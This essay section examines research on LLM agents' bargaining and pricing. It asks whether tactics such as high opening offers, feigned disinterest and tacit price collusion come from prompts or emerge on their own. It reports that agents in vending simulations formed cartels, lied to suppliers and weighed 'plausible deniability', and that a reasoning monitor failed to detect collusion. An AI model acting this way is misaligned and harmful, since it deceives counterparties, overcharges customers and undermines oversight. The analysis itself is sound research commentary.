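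Another objection is that a goal that implies a tactic amounts to a script for it, even if the prompt never states the tactic. This is reasonable for "haggle", where the step from the word to the tactic is short, but not for chess. "Win the game" implies the best move in every position where a win is available, yet no one would say that a person who typed those words had found the moves. How much credit an agent deserves depends on how much work it takes to get from the goal to the tactic, and getting to a high opening offer takes little.

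A model that learned to haggle from human text can still be strategic, just as human negotiators can be strategic with tactics they learned from others. Many sceptics argue that such a model is only imitating, but this confuses where a tactic came from with how the agent uses it now. Suppose two sellers learned to open high from the same manual. One opens high with everybody. The other does so only when the buyer can make a counteroffer and doesn't know the seller's minimum. The second seller is using the tactic strategically, even though both learned it from the same source.

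The sceptics are right that one high opening can't show which kind of seller produced it, since both open high in an ordinary sale. There is also more reason to suspect habit in a model than in a person. Anagnou and Salge argue that human tendencies probably became established because they paid off in human groups, whereas a model inherits only "a statistical shadow of human behaviour" from text. The tendency may therefore appear where it serves no purpose, such as when a seller asks $50 even though it can make only one offer.

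### What "novel" and "autonomous" add

A tactic may be new to the prompt, new to the model, or new to human bargaining, so "novel" needs a comparison. As far as anyone can tell, the card seller's high opening was new only to the prompt, and "unscripted" already covers that. Krakauer and colleagues make a related complaint about claims that models acquired abilities without specific training. Such claims assume that the ability is truly new and doesn't rest on memorised text, which in their judgement nobody had conclusively verified. A tactic new to human bargaining would be much more interesting, and its novelty would be easier to argue for, because it could be compared with the many written accounts of how people bargain.

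"Autonomous" has an even wider range of meanings. Junprung writes that after the buyer's opening line each agent "responds autonomously", which means only that a program passed the messages and no person typed the replies. The word can also mean that the agent chose its own means to a goal that someone else set, as the salesman did. The card seller was partly autonomous in this sense, since its prompt didn't set the opening price. In the strongest sense, an autonomous agent chooses its own goals. Nothing in the card sale suggests that, because Junprung supplied the goal of a high price.

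Philosophers use "emergent" in another sense. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau uses "autonomy" to mean that an explanation of a large-scale pattern can hold without tracing every part beneath it. "The seller opened high to leave room for concessions" would be such an explanation, if true, and it could be true even of an agent that did not choose its goal.

Junprung's phrase "novel strategies autonomously" suggests new tactics and independent choice, but the evidence supports only an unscripted tactic and messages that no human wrote. A company deciding whether to trust a sales agent could conclude from the phrase that the agent might pursue aims nobody gave it. The evidence points to a more ordinary risk, that an agent given a plain commercial goal will use the methods people use to reach it, including the ones its owner would have forbidden if asked.

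## How goals, personas and instructions change bargaining tactics

If a prompt induces a tactic, changing the right words in the prompt should make the tactic rarer or weaker. Several groups of researchers have changed prompts, mostly by telling agents to open high or to act in a certain manner, such as cunning or desperate, and in most of these experiments the bargaining changed a good deal. But none of them removed the price goal and recorded what happened to the opening price, which is the test needed for the card sale.

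### Telling a seller to open high

*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. The researchers took 161 items from a collection of Craigslist negotiations, each with a target price for the seller and a lower one for the buyer. In the baseline condition, the seller's prompt gave the item, its description, the target price and a randomly generated personality. In the second, the researchers added a short passage that explained anchoring and told the seller to "make an initial offer higher than the target price". In the third, they also warned the buyer about the tactic and suggested ways to resist it. The same model played both sides, and two runs per item gave 322 simulations in each condition.

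The researchers scored each sale on a scale where 1 means that the seller got its target price and 0 means that it got the lowest price it should accept. They used this lowest price only for scoring and never showed it to the agents. They set it 30% of the way up from the buyer's target to the seller's. For an apartment with targets of $2,550 and $1,530, the lowest acceptable price was therefore $1,836. A deal at $2,150 scored 0.44, and a deal at $2,450 scored 0.86.

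| Model on both sides | Baseline | Seller told to open high | Buyer also warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The instruction raised the seller's average score with every model. For the apartment, a gain as large as GPT-4o's would be worth about $264 to the seller, and one as large as Llama 3's about $450. Individual sales varied widely around these averages, partly because the two targets were close together for some items. For a stool with targets of $15 and $13, a $1 change in price moves the score by 0.71.

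The prompt in this experiment specifies the high opening, so the result doesn't show that a goal can produce one. The baseline prompt also included a goal, since it instructed the seller to bargain "to get a higher deal price". The comparison suggests that this goal was only partly effective in getting sellers to open high and hold firm, because the extra passage would have changed little if they had already been doing so.

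Takenami and colleagues report final prices but not average opening prices, so the paper doesn't show how often baseline sellers opened above their target. In their sample dialogues about the apartment, though, GPT-4o's baseline seller opened at exactly its $2,550 target and settled for $2,150, while the instructed seller opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The final price rose by $300, more than the $200 rise in the opening price, because the instructed seller also conceded $100 less. The added passage told it to "gain an advantage in the negotiation", which may have made it tougher throughout. One pair of dialogues can't establish that, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole gain to the higher opening price.

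A seller's opening offer can depend a lot on which number the prompt supplies. The baseline apartment seller had a target of $2,550 and quoted it, while the card seller had only a minimum of $20 and had to choose a higher figure itself.

Two features of the design limit what a company can learn from the scores. The buyer's prompt allowed it to accept a higher price if the item was really good or came with perks, a line the researchers included to keep talks from collapsing. This left little chance of seeing the main risk of a high opening offer, which is losing the sale. And because each model bargained against itself, Llama 3's low baseline score could be due as much to Llama buyers resisting higher prices as to Llama sellers not pushing for them.

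Even so, the models differed much less once the prompt told them what to do. The range of their scores fell from 0.46 at baseline to 0.20 with the instruction. When the goal is vague, a model's behavior seems to depend more on what it learned in training.

When ordinary models played the buyer, warning them recovered only part of the buyer's loss. But when QwQ, a version of Qwen2.5 trained to reason at length, played the buyer and was warned, the seller gained nothing on average from its instruction.

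### Cunning, desperate and competitive agents

A persona is, at least in principle, a less direct kind of instruction. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) tested personas with GPT-4, now a very old model. One agent never had a persona. The other either had none, was told to be "cunning and sly" and insult its opponent, or was told to "fake being desperate" and beg. Each pairing played 80 rounds of each of three games.

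In one game, an agent with no persona had $100 to divide with another agent, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. When the other agent had no persona either, it almost never got more than half. With a cunning persona, it got more than half in 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff stayed at about $49 because more of its games ended with nothing. Pretending to be desperate worked better, raising payoffs by as much as 20%.

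These personas are more like scripts, because the desperate prompt includes instructions to deceive and the cunning prompt includes instructions to insult. A desperate buyer with 100 units of play money, willing to pay 60, told the seller that its funds were "so limited". This was false, but the model was following instructions to act this way, so the lie is poor evidence that it found the strategy itself.

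The personas also appear to have changed the opening bids, although neither persona mentioned them. In the examples that Bianchi and colleagues print, a cunning buyer bid 10 and a desperate buyer bid 45. The cunning buyer's private reasoning was that a low offer would leave room to negotiate, and it gave a separate reason for adding an insult, which would "fit the cunning and sly character I am supposed to portray". The desperate buyer reasoned that too low a bid might offend the seller. These are only two examples, and the two sellers may have asked different prices.

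Bianchi and colleagues also found that sellers who opened higher ended with higher prices, with a correlation of 0.716, and they took this as a sign of anchoring. But the seller's cost varied randomly between 20 and 40 from game to game. A seller with a higher cost has reason to open higher and to hold out for more, so some of the correlation would appear even if first offers had no effect on final prices. Takenami and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, because they added an instruction while keeping the items and target prices the same.

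When the researchers gave a buyer a limit roughly ten times the seller's cost, it answered the seller's price with a *higher* one in 41% of games, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer. Describing the buyer as "self-interested" made no significant difference, so the behavior is hard to attribute to the goal wording. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 treated bargaining as meeting in the middle, even when the middle was above the price already on offer.

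*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* extended the sales game to six models and seven personas over 1,737 rounds. The item cost the seller 40 units and the buyer would pay at most 60, so a price of 50 split the gains evenly.

| Persona | Average price when the seller had it | Average price when the buyer had it |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 56.0 | 46.4 |
| Cunning | 55.1 | 47.0 |
| Selfish | 51.6 | 49.0 |
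| None | 47.5 | 51.0 |
| Desperate | 47.5 | 46.7 |
| Cooperative | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| Altruistic | 43.6 | 52.3 |

The choice of persona moved the seller's average price by about 12 units and the buyer's by about 6. The choice of model mattered about as much. Average prices differed by 15 units between seller models, from 40.1 with Gemini 1.5 Flash (barely break-even) to 55.1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 6 units between buyer models. A persona effect found with one model may also be much smaller with another. On the study's measure of how far personas move a seller's price, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.0 and GPT-4 Turbo 5.1.

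Pretending to be desperate helped buyers but did not raise the average price that sellers got. One possible reason is an error in the prompt. In the sample negotiation, a desperate seller is instructed to "Beg and plead to lower the ZUP you have to spend" (ZUP is the play money), which is a buyer's aim. If every desperate seller had the same line, the result reflects the confusing prompt as much as desperation.

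This was the seller that opened at 80, twice its production cost, to leave itself room to come down. Its persona wasn't competitive and didn't mention openings. Its goal line told it to sell the item and gave the production cost, but didn't ask for the highest price. So a seller can open high without being prompted to compete or maximise the price. The goal line was also ambiguous enough to produce the opposite behaviour. Bianchi and colleagues used a nearly identical line and found that GPT-3.5 seemed to interpret it as an order to sell for exactly 40 in 20% of its sales games.

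The study says competitive agents often set a high anchor, but it doesn't give opening prices by persona, so it can't show whether competitive sellers earned more by opening higher or by conceding less. It also counts both failed negotiations and sales at exactly 50 as draws, which hides any sales that competitive agents lost by failing to reach a deal.

### Prompts written by competition entrants

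The competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran is the best evidence of how much a prompt can matter when the model stays the same. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini at a low temperature and met every other agent, so chance and easy opponents explain little of the differences between agents' average gains. In the sale of a used table, those averages ranged from $3.46 to $61.29.

That range exaggerates the usual difference between prompts. A failed negotiation counted as zero, and one agent reached a deal in only 9% of its negotiations, so the worst average may come from an agent that rarely made a deal. The standard deviation was about $8 around a mean of $37, which is still a large effect for text alone.

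To find out which wording mattered, the researchers had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. One of them rated a fifth of the prompts by hand and gave similar scores. Agents with warmer prompts closed more deals but claimed less of the money in those deals. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will keep negotiating anyway.

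The scores are only a rough guide to cause and effect, because nobody assigned warmth at random. An entrant who wrote a warm prompt may also have written a longer or more careful one. The instructions to GPT-4.5 also gave advice about "how to set anchors" as an example of dominance, so an instruction to open high counted toward a prompt's dominance score. Part of the link between dominance and money may therefore come from agents following instructions rather than choosing tactics themselves.

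The organisers also tried to give prompts as much influence as possible. They chose the model and the low temperature because agents then followed instructions more faithfully. Every system prompt began with "Pretend that you have never learned anything about negotiation" and told the agent to base its behaviour entirely on the entrant's advice. A model can't forget its training on request, but in pilot tests agents were significantly more likely to follow the entrant's strategy with this preface. This suggests that without it, something other than the entrant's advice was also shaping their bargaining, probably habits from training. An ordinary sales prompt has no such preface, so it may steer its agent less.

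### A marketplace where aggressive instructions made little difference

Anthropic's *Project Deal* seems to suggest the opposite. A Claude model interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. One wanted it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". Anthropic turned each interview into a system prompt and ran the market four times. The 186 deals in one run were real, and the other three runs were for research. In two of the research runs, each employee's agent was equally likely to be Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

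Sellers who asked their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item. But they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and when Anthropic controlled for asking price, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid $0.56 more than others, which was also not significant. The choice of model had a clearer effect. For the same item, an Opus agent sold for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and bought for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12.

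The evidence for the model effect is much stronger than the evidence for the instruction effect. Anthropic assigned the models at random in those two runs, so employees with Opus and employees with Haiku should otherwise have been alike. But employees chose their own instructions, and those who wanted a hard bargainer may have owned different things or cared more about money. Claude also decided from the interviews who counted as aggressive.

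An aggressive instruction may also have had an effect even though the result wasn't significant. The figures for buyers imply a margin of error of roughly $4 either way, so an experiment of this size might have missed a saving as large as the one from using Opus.

Controlling for the asking price raises another problem, because the asking price was part of the prompt. An owner who tells the agent to ask $60 for something worth $30 has told it to open high, whatever tone it takes. If little effect remains after controlling for that price, this shows at most that words like "negotiate hard" add little once a prompt already contains prices, not that prompts have no effect on what a seller earns. The raw $6 doesn't show that prompts do have an effect, since owners may have asked more for things that were worth more.

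The agents did respond to their instructions, but an instruction can change an agent's manner completely without changing its prices. When one employee asked for the style of "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", his agent described itself tipping its dusty hat and wiping a tear from its eye as it bought a folding bike.

The sale of a lab-grown ruby is the reverse case, with the same owner and different models. Opus asked $60 and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid. Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35. Because the owner's instructions were the same, the $20 difference in opening price must come from the models or from chance. Anthropic picked this sale as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often or how much the models' opening prices differed.

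### Why the results differ

Anthropic notes that its finding is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed. The experiments above suggest several reasons for the disagreement, and the most convincing is how specific the wording was. The largest and most consistent effects came from the instruction about a number, "Make an initial offer higher than the target price." "Negotiate hard" describes an attitude, so the agent has to work out for itself what to do.

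A persona's effect also depends on what else is in the prompt. Sellers in the buy-and-sell game knew their cost but had to choose an asking price, which gave a competitive persona plenty to influence. Employees in *Project Deal* supplied asking prices and minimums before their agents started writing, so a persona had less to influence.

Differences in scoring explain some of the conflict. Cunning agents in the $100 game won far more often but earned no more on average, so whether the persona seems to work depends on which measure is reported. Scoring can't explain all of it, because *Project Deal* found no clear gain even among completed sales, and no sign that aggressive sellers sold less often.

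GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini are also much older than Opus 4.5, and a stronger model may already bargain about as hard as it would if told to "negotiate hard". This is a guess, and the persona study is some evidence against it, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both the best seller of the six models and the most responsive to personas. Randomly assigning aggressive and friendly instructions to the same employees' agents would test the guess, and both *Project Deal* findings would then rest on random assignment.

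Instructions raise what sellers earn, personas seem to shift first bids, and wording affects price-fixing between selling agents. In the dispute about the card sale, this makes it hard to argue that opening prices are independent of the prompt. But these results don't show that the prompt explains everything, since GPT-4o and Llama 3 reached very different prices when given the same goal and no instruction about openings.

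### Deception in art auctions

The same difficulty arises with deception, a more serious tactic. *Do Language Models Deceive?*, a 2026 study of simulated art auctions, reports "emergent strategic deception" in 44% of competitive interactions "without explicit instruction". Agents pretended not to be interested in works they wanted, for example, and their private reasoning differed from what they told the other bidders.

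"Without explicit instruction" means only that the prompt didn't dictate a tactic. A prompt can still suggest deception in other ways, such as through the form in which agents have to reply. The agents in this study classified their own tactics under headings such as false disinterest and strategic misdirection. If the reply form listed those headings, every bidder could see that feigning disinterest was a recognised move in this auction, and perhaps an expected one. Even a blank space labelled "tactic" implies that an honest bid is not enough. The effect would be weaker if the agents labelled their tactics only after the auction. Unless we know exactly what the form contained and when the agents filled it in, we can't attribute the 44% to the models.

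Having agents label their own tactics affects the count of tactics as well as the agents' behaviour. A bidder that says little about a painting may be bluffing or may have nothing to say. If the agent chooses its own label from a list made up mostly of tricks, ordinary reticence can be counted as a trick.

Separate spaces for public and private reasoning, which are common in bargaining research, may have a similar influence, since asking for both suggests that they could differ. Bianchi and colleagues' standard prompt tells the agent that its reasoning won't reach the other player and that it can decide whether to disclose its resources and goals. This layout helps researchers find out what an agent planned, but it also makes concealment an obvious option. Leading prompts are common in simulations generally, and an audit found that about half of them constrain the outcome.

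Some deception appears without such cues. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested whether earlier reports of premeditated deception reflected the agents or the way researchers had tested them. They put agents running on GPT-5.4 in a resource-gathering simulation with free conversation and no mention of deception or strategy. They counted 21.65% of messages as deceptive among agents with competing goals and 28.65% among agents with fully aligned goals.

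So a form that names deceptive tactics isn't necessary for deception, and it would be wrong to dismiss the auction result as nothing but an artefact. The higher rate among allies, however, undermines the auction study's conclusion that competition induces the behaviour. If agents with nothing to gain from misleading each other do it more often than rivals, a high rate among rival bidders doesn't show that rivalry was the cause. (The 44% and the 28.65% can't be compared directly, since one is a share of interactions and the other a share of messages.)

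A better test would add the suspect elements one at a time. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) does this with a simulated trading agent. One prompt gives the agent only its role as an automated system managing a company's portfolio. Another also tells it to preserve a position's gains and says that compliance staff review every report, which gives it a reason to hide something. An auction version could start with bidders who know only that they are bidding, then add the goal of paying little, then the private reasoning, then the list of tactics. If false disinterest appeared only with the list, the list would have induced it. If it appeared among bidders who had only a role, none of the additions could be necessary, but the model might still have learned the strategy in pretraining rather than invented it, as the trading study concludes about its own role-only condition.

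## Price-fixing by selling agents that were not told to collude

In haggling experiments, nobody can calculate what the seller should have asked, so it is partly a matter of opinion whether $50 for a Charizard card was inflated. Experiments on repeated pricing have a benchmark that can be calculated. Two or more agents sell similar products in a simulated market, each sets a price every period, and the experimenter uses a formula to turn the prices into sales. The same formula gives the price that competing firms would charge and the price that a single owner of all the firms would charge. If agents settle well above the competitive price and nobody told them to cooperate, they are using an unscripted tactic, and the experimenter can measure how far it raises prices.

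Keeping prices up resembles opening high, but follows less directly from the seller's goal. Asking for a high price is an obvious way for a card seller to get one. A shop that wants high profits, however, has an obvious reason to undercut the shop next door, and should keep its prices up only if it expects its rival to do so too.

### A market with two known prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran the experiment that most later studies copy, and they added a newer model in a version dated August 2026. Two firms each make a product for $1 a unit. If they charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first firm sells this many units:

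*q*₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / (e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + e^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1)

The formula divides 100 possible sales among the two firms and a third option, buying from neither, which the 1 represents. The competitive price is $1.47. When both firms charge it, each earns about $22 a period, and neither can earn more by changing its price alone. If both charge $1.92, the price a monopolist owning both firms would choose, each earns about $34. That price is hard to sustain because a firm that cuts to $1.65 while the other stays at $1.92 earns about $41, and the other earns about $20.

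Firms collude tacitly when they keep prices up by watching each other, without an agreement. Fish and colleagues use the broader term "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without a human designing them to, even if the algorithms don't intend to collude.

### Two prompts that differ in their last lines

A GPT-4 agent set the price for each of two competing firms over 300 periods. Before each decision, an agent received both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. It did not see the demand formula and could not message its rival. Its prompt did not say that the rival was a program.

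Both prompts told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore many strategies. The first, here called the profit prompt, then repeated the goal and warned that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, the undercutting prompt, invited risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times. In the last 50 periods, agents with the undercutting prompt charged $1.69 on average and earned $28.62, a little over halfway from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit. Agents with the profit prompt charged significantly more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and earned close to the monopoly profit.

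These results offer support to both sides of the dispute about emergence. Agents kept prices up under both prompts, although neither prompt describes doing so. But how strongly they did it depended on a few lines that a shop owner might write without much thought, so the strength of the tactic was prompt-induced.

The line about undercutting gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether a lower price usually sells more, agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20. The line seems to have changed how they used a fact they already knew. But the experiment can't isolate the line's effect, because the prompts also differ on risk and on when the agent should settle on a strategy.

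A companion experiment with auctions made a cleaner comparison because its two prompts differed only in one reminder. Two bidders repeatedly competed for an item worth the same amount to both, and the winner paid its own bid. One prompt reminded them that lower bids bring higher profits when they win, and the other that higher bids win more often, both of which are true. Bidders given the first reminder earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, while those given the second bid almost the full value and earned 0.6%. The choice of reminder therefore determined whether the bidders colluded to any meaningful extent.

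An agent's prices also depend on how its rival behaves. When Fish and colleagues gave one firm the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt, the agent with the profit prompt charged more than its rival and earned less. It also charged less than it would have if both agents had been given the profit prompt.

In economic theory, firms that care little about future profits have less reason to fear a price war, so they should find it harder to keep prices up. When Fish and colleagues rewrote the undercutting prompt to say that profit received sooner is always better, the average price moved by less than a cent. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, changed the goal more drastically. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and the prompt set how far ahead each agent should maximise profit. Two agents with long horizons charged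 22% more than the competitive price, and two with short horizons charged roughly the competitive price. When one agent had a long horizon and the other a short one, prices were 10% above it. Changing only the goal was therefore enough to stop the agents from keeping prices up, which is the kind of evidence missing from Junprung's card sale.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit prompt with GPT-5.2. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit was $27.19, a bit less than halfway from the competitive to the monopoly level. GPT-5.2 still showed the tendency, though more weakly than GPT-4. They didn't repeat the undercutting prompt, so this test doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 is as sensitive to wording as GPT-4.

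DeepSeek-V3.1 is at least as sensitive to the wording of the prompt as GPT-4. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) gave it both prompts. Across the seven runs per prompt that used the basic currency scale, agents charged an average of $1.73 with the profit prompt and $1.40, which is below the competitive price, with the undercutting prompt. The wording largely determined whether DeepSeek-V3.1 agents colluded at all, whereas with GPT-4 it affected how much they colluded.

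### Replacing an agent's written plan

The agents' plans offer a clue to why they kept prices up. Of the 88,419 sentences that Fish and colleagues collected, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt. Still, a plan might accompany a price without influencing it. To find out, Fish and colleagues used a method they call implantation:

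1. They chose three sentences about avoiding price wars from plans that agents had written. One began "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price".
2. They went back to a finished run and restored it to the moment before an agent set its price, in one of periods 2 to 13.
3. They replaced that agent's plan with one of the sentences and erased its insights, but left its instructions and the price history alone.
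4. They had the model set a price again and compared it with the price in the original run.

They did this for both agents in all 42 runs, which gave 3,024 comparisons. Prices rose by 3.9 cents on average. When they implanted four sentences that favoured undercutting, prices fell by 3.8 cents.

This is much better evidence of cause than a correlation between plans and prices. Erasing the insights might itself change a price, but the researchers erased them in both experiments and prices moved in opposite directions, so the erasure can't easily explain the 7.7-cent difference between the two. What an agent has written in its plan affects the price it charges, in the direction a human reader would expect.

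It is less clear how much of the high pricing this explains. A rise of 3.9 cents is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and the agents rarely wrote about price wars unprompted. The method also measured single prices early in a run, not the prices the market eventually reached. Fish and colleagues found a smaller rise with the profit prompt (2.0 cents) than with the undercutting prompt (5.8 cents), and they infer that the profit prompt already inclines agents to avoid price wars. Alternatively, those agents may have started with higher prices and had less room to raise them.

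Implantation also can't show where the concern about price wars came from. An agent's plan is part of the text it receives in the next period, so replacing the plan amounts to editing the prompt. The results are consistent with the instructions shaping the plans and the plans shaping the prices. But the model already had its own associations with price wars, and Fish and colleagues say that what in its training produced them remains an open question.

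It is also doubtful that the threat of retaliation kept prices up, as it does in textbook tacit collusion. Fish and colleagues estimate that if a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the profit prompt would cut its own by about 1 cent in the next period, and an agent with the undercutting prompt by about a fifth of a cent. Such a mild response would do little to deter a firm that could gain $7 a period by undercutting, although these averages could hide stronger reactions to large cuts.

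An agent's reasoning can be a poor guide to the price it will charge, even when the reasoning influences that price. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added a fixed pattern of numbers to a small DeepSeek model's internal activity as it wrote. Depending on the pattern's strength, the agents' profits ranged from about the competitive level to 78% of the way up to the monopoly level. Another model read the agents' reasoning and estimated the probability that they were colluding, but its average estimate stayed between 32% and 34% across that range. A panel of seven models did no better at telling the competitive agents from the collusive ones.

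### Telling agents to collude, or not to

The same researchers also tested prompts that mention collusion. They used the two-firm market with an opening round near the competitive price, and ran each prompt 20 times. The table gives average prices and a profit index on which 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

| Instruction | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
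| Maximise profit, with a hint of collusive practices | $1.66 | 0.32 |
| Maximise profit and collude | $1.78 | 0.61 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 0.01 |

An open instruction to collude raised the index from 0.44 to 0.61. The increase is modest, and the margins of error overlap. Most of the collusion was already present without the instruction.

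Forbidding collusion lowered the firms' profit index but raised the average price almost to the monopoly level, and adding a definition of a cartel raised the price further. The paper concludes that tacit collusion persists even when the prompt forbids it, but these figures don't establish that. An index of 0.19 with a margin of error of 0.28 is compatible with no collusive profit, and the prices look more like the result of bad decisions than of a conspiracy.

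The model in these tests was small, with 7 billion weights. The researchers report that the same anti-collusion prompts worked better on GPT-5.4. A company therefore can't assume that an instruction tested on one model will have the same effect on another, or even that it will push prices in the same direction.

### One prompt, four models

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) gave the same prompt to models from four companies to find out how much the sellers' pricing depends on the model. The prompt was a shortened version of the profit prompt and didn't mention undercutting, coordination or competitors' strategies. Lee ran 20 markets for each model. Each market had four sellers, all run by the same model, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05.

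| Model | Average opening price | Average final price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.50 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.00 | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 2.74 | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.87 | 2.62 | −0.15 |

Every seller got the same prompt wording, so the differences must come from the models. GPT-5 nano had a low index because its prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying, not because it competed.

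The opening prices are directly relevant to the card sale because they show that a high first price can evidently be a fixed response of a particular model to a particular prompt. Every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model, including the mixed markets. Lee left random sampling on, so these models could have varied their openings, as the other two did. The response may still depend on the prompt's wording, since the prompt allowed prices from 0 to 5 and 2.50 is halfway.

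A lasting high price isn't necessarily a good strategy either. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, all the sellers stayed at 3.00, where each earned less than half of the competitive profit. In their notes, the sellers called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. After the first 30 periods, Claude and Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only about one time in five, which is further evidence that fear of punishment didn't keep prices high.

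Mixing models also changes the results, sometimes raising the index and sometimes lowering it. Markets with two Claude and two Gemini sellers had an index of 0.92, higher than either model reached alone. The index was 0.33 in markets with Claude and DeepSeek sellers, and 0.02 in markets with one seller from each of the four companies. Averaged over every combination, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets.

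Keppo and colleagues found more reason to expect collusion to break down. When only one of two sellers had good access to data on its competitor's past prices, prices fell from 22% above the competitive level to 7% above it. Pairing a larger version of DeepSeek's model with a smaller one barely changed prices, which were 21% above the competitive level. Prices were 36% above that level with three sellers, 11% with four and only 3% with five. Yet four Claude sellers in Lee's experiment charged over 40% more than the competitive price, so four sellers aren't enough to protect customers from every model.

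Lee used each company's cheapest model at the lowest reasoning level, and larger models from the same companies might rank differently. Still, the experiment shows that "language models collude" is too general a claim, even when the prompt and the market are fixed.

### Cartels in a vending-machine simulation

In all these experiments, sellers could communicate only through prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, they can write to each other. It is the competitive version of a test in which, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, including stocking the machine and negotiating with suppliers. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location, and the Japanese site TechFeed explains that they can email, trade with and pay one another.

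The system prompt tells the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. It doesn't mention cartels or lying, so the agent fixed prices and lied without being told to. But "whatever it takes" comes closer to permitting such conduct than "maximise profit" does, and a human employee given that instruction might reasonably wonder what misconduct the boss would overlook.

Models given the same task differ in whether they propose or accept price-fixing. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five runs with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. But GPT-5.5 had joined price cartels in earlier runs against other models, so its refusals here may have depended on which models it faced.

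Five runs is a small sample, but Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap that large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. But the share of its emails devoted to coordination was more than twice Opus 4.8's, so the number of emails doesn't fully explain the difference in cartel formation.

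These agents sometimes described their proposals as collusion. In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "off the table" because it was unethical and illegal, but later considered presenting a pricing agreement as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Such reasoning fits deliberate price-fixing much better than anything in Fish and colleagues' experiment. The reasoning also included remarks that the customers were only simulated, so it may not predict what the model would do in a real shop.

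An agent can propose fixing prices as a way to undercut its rivals. In a July 2026 run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol competed against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). Opus 5 also broke truces with its competitors, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). A simple count of agreements would include Sol's proposal as cooperation, even though Sol used it to undercut rivals who had agreed not to go below $2.15.

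The agents' dealings with suppliers are closer to ordinary haggling. According to the website Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was "a loyal customer ordering 500+ units monthly exclusively from you" and won a 40% price cut, although it had bought from competitors. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. Like the card seller's invented minimum, a buyer's invented rival offer makes the other side believe that there is less room to bargain.

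Opus 4.8, released between those two models, had largely stopped using such tactics, though Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that it still joined cartels, less often than its predecessors. If the task and its goal stayed the same, the change must come from how Anthropic trained each model. The goal wording may still matter, because these comparisons change the model but keep the instruction to do whatever it takes. They can't show how many of the lies and cartels would remain without that instruction.

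### Regulating prompts or models

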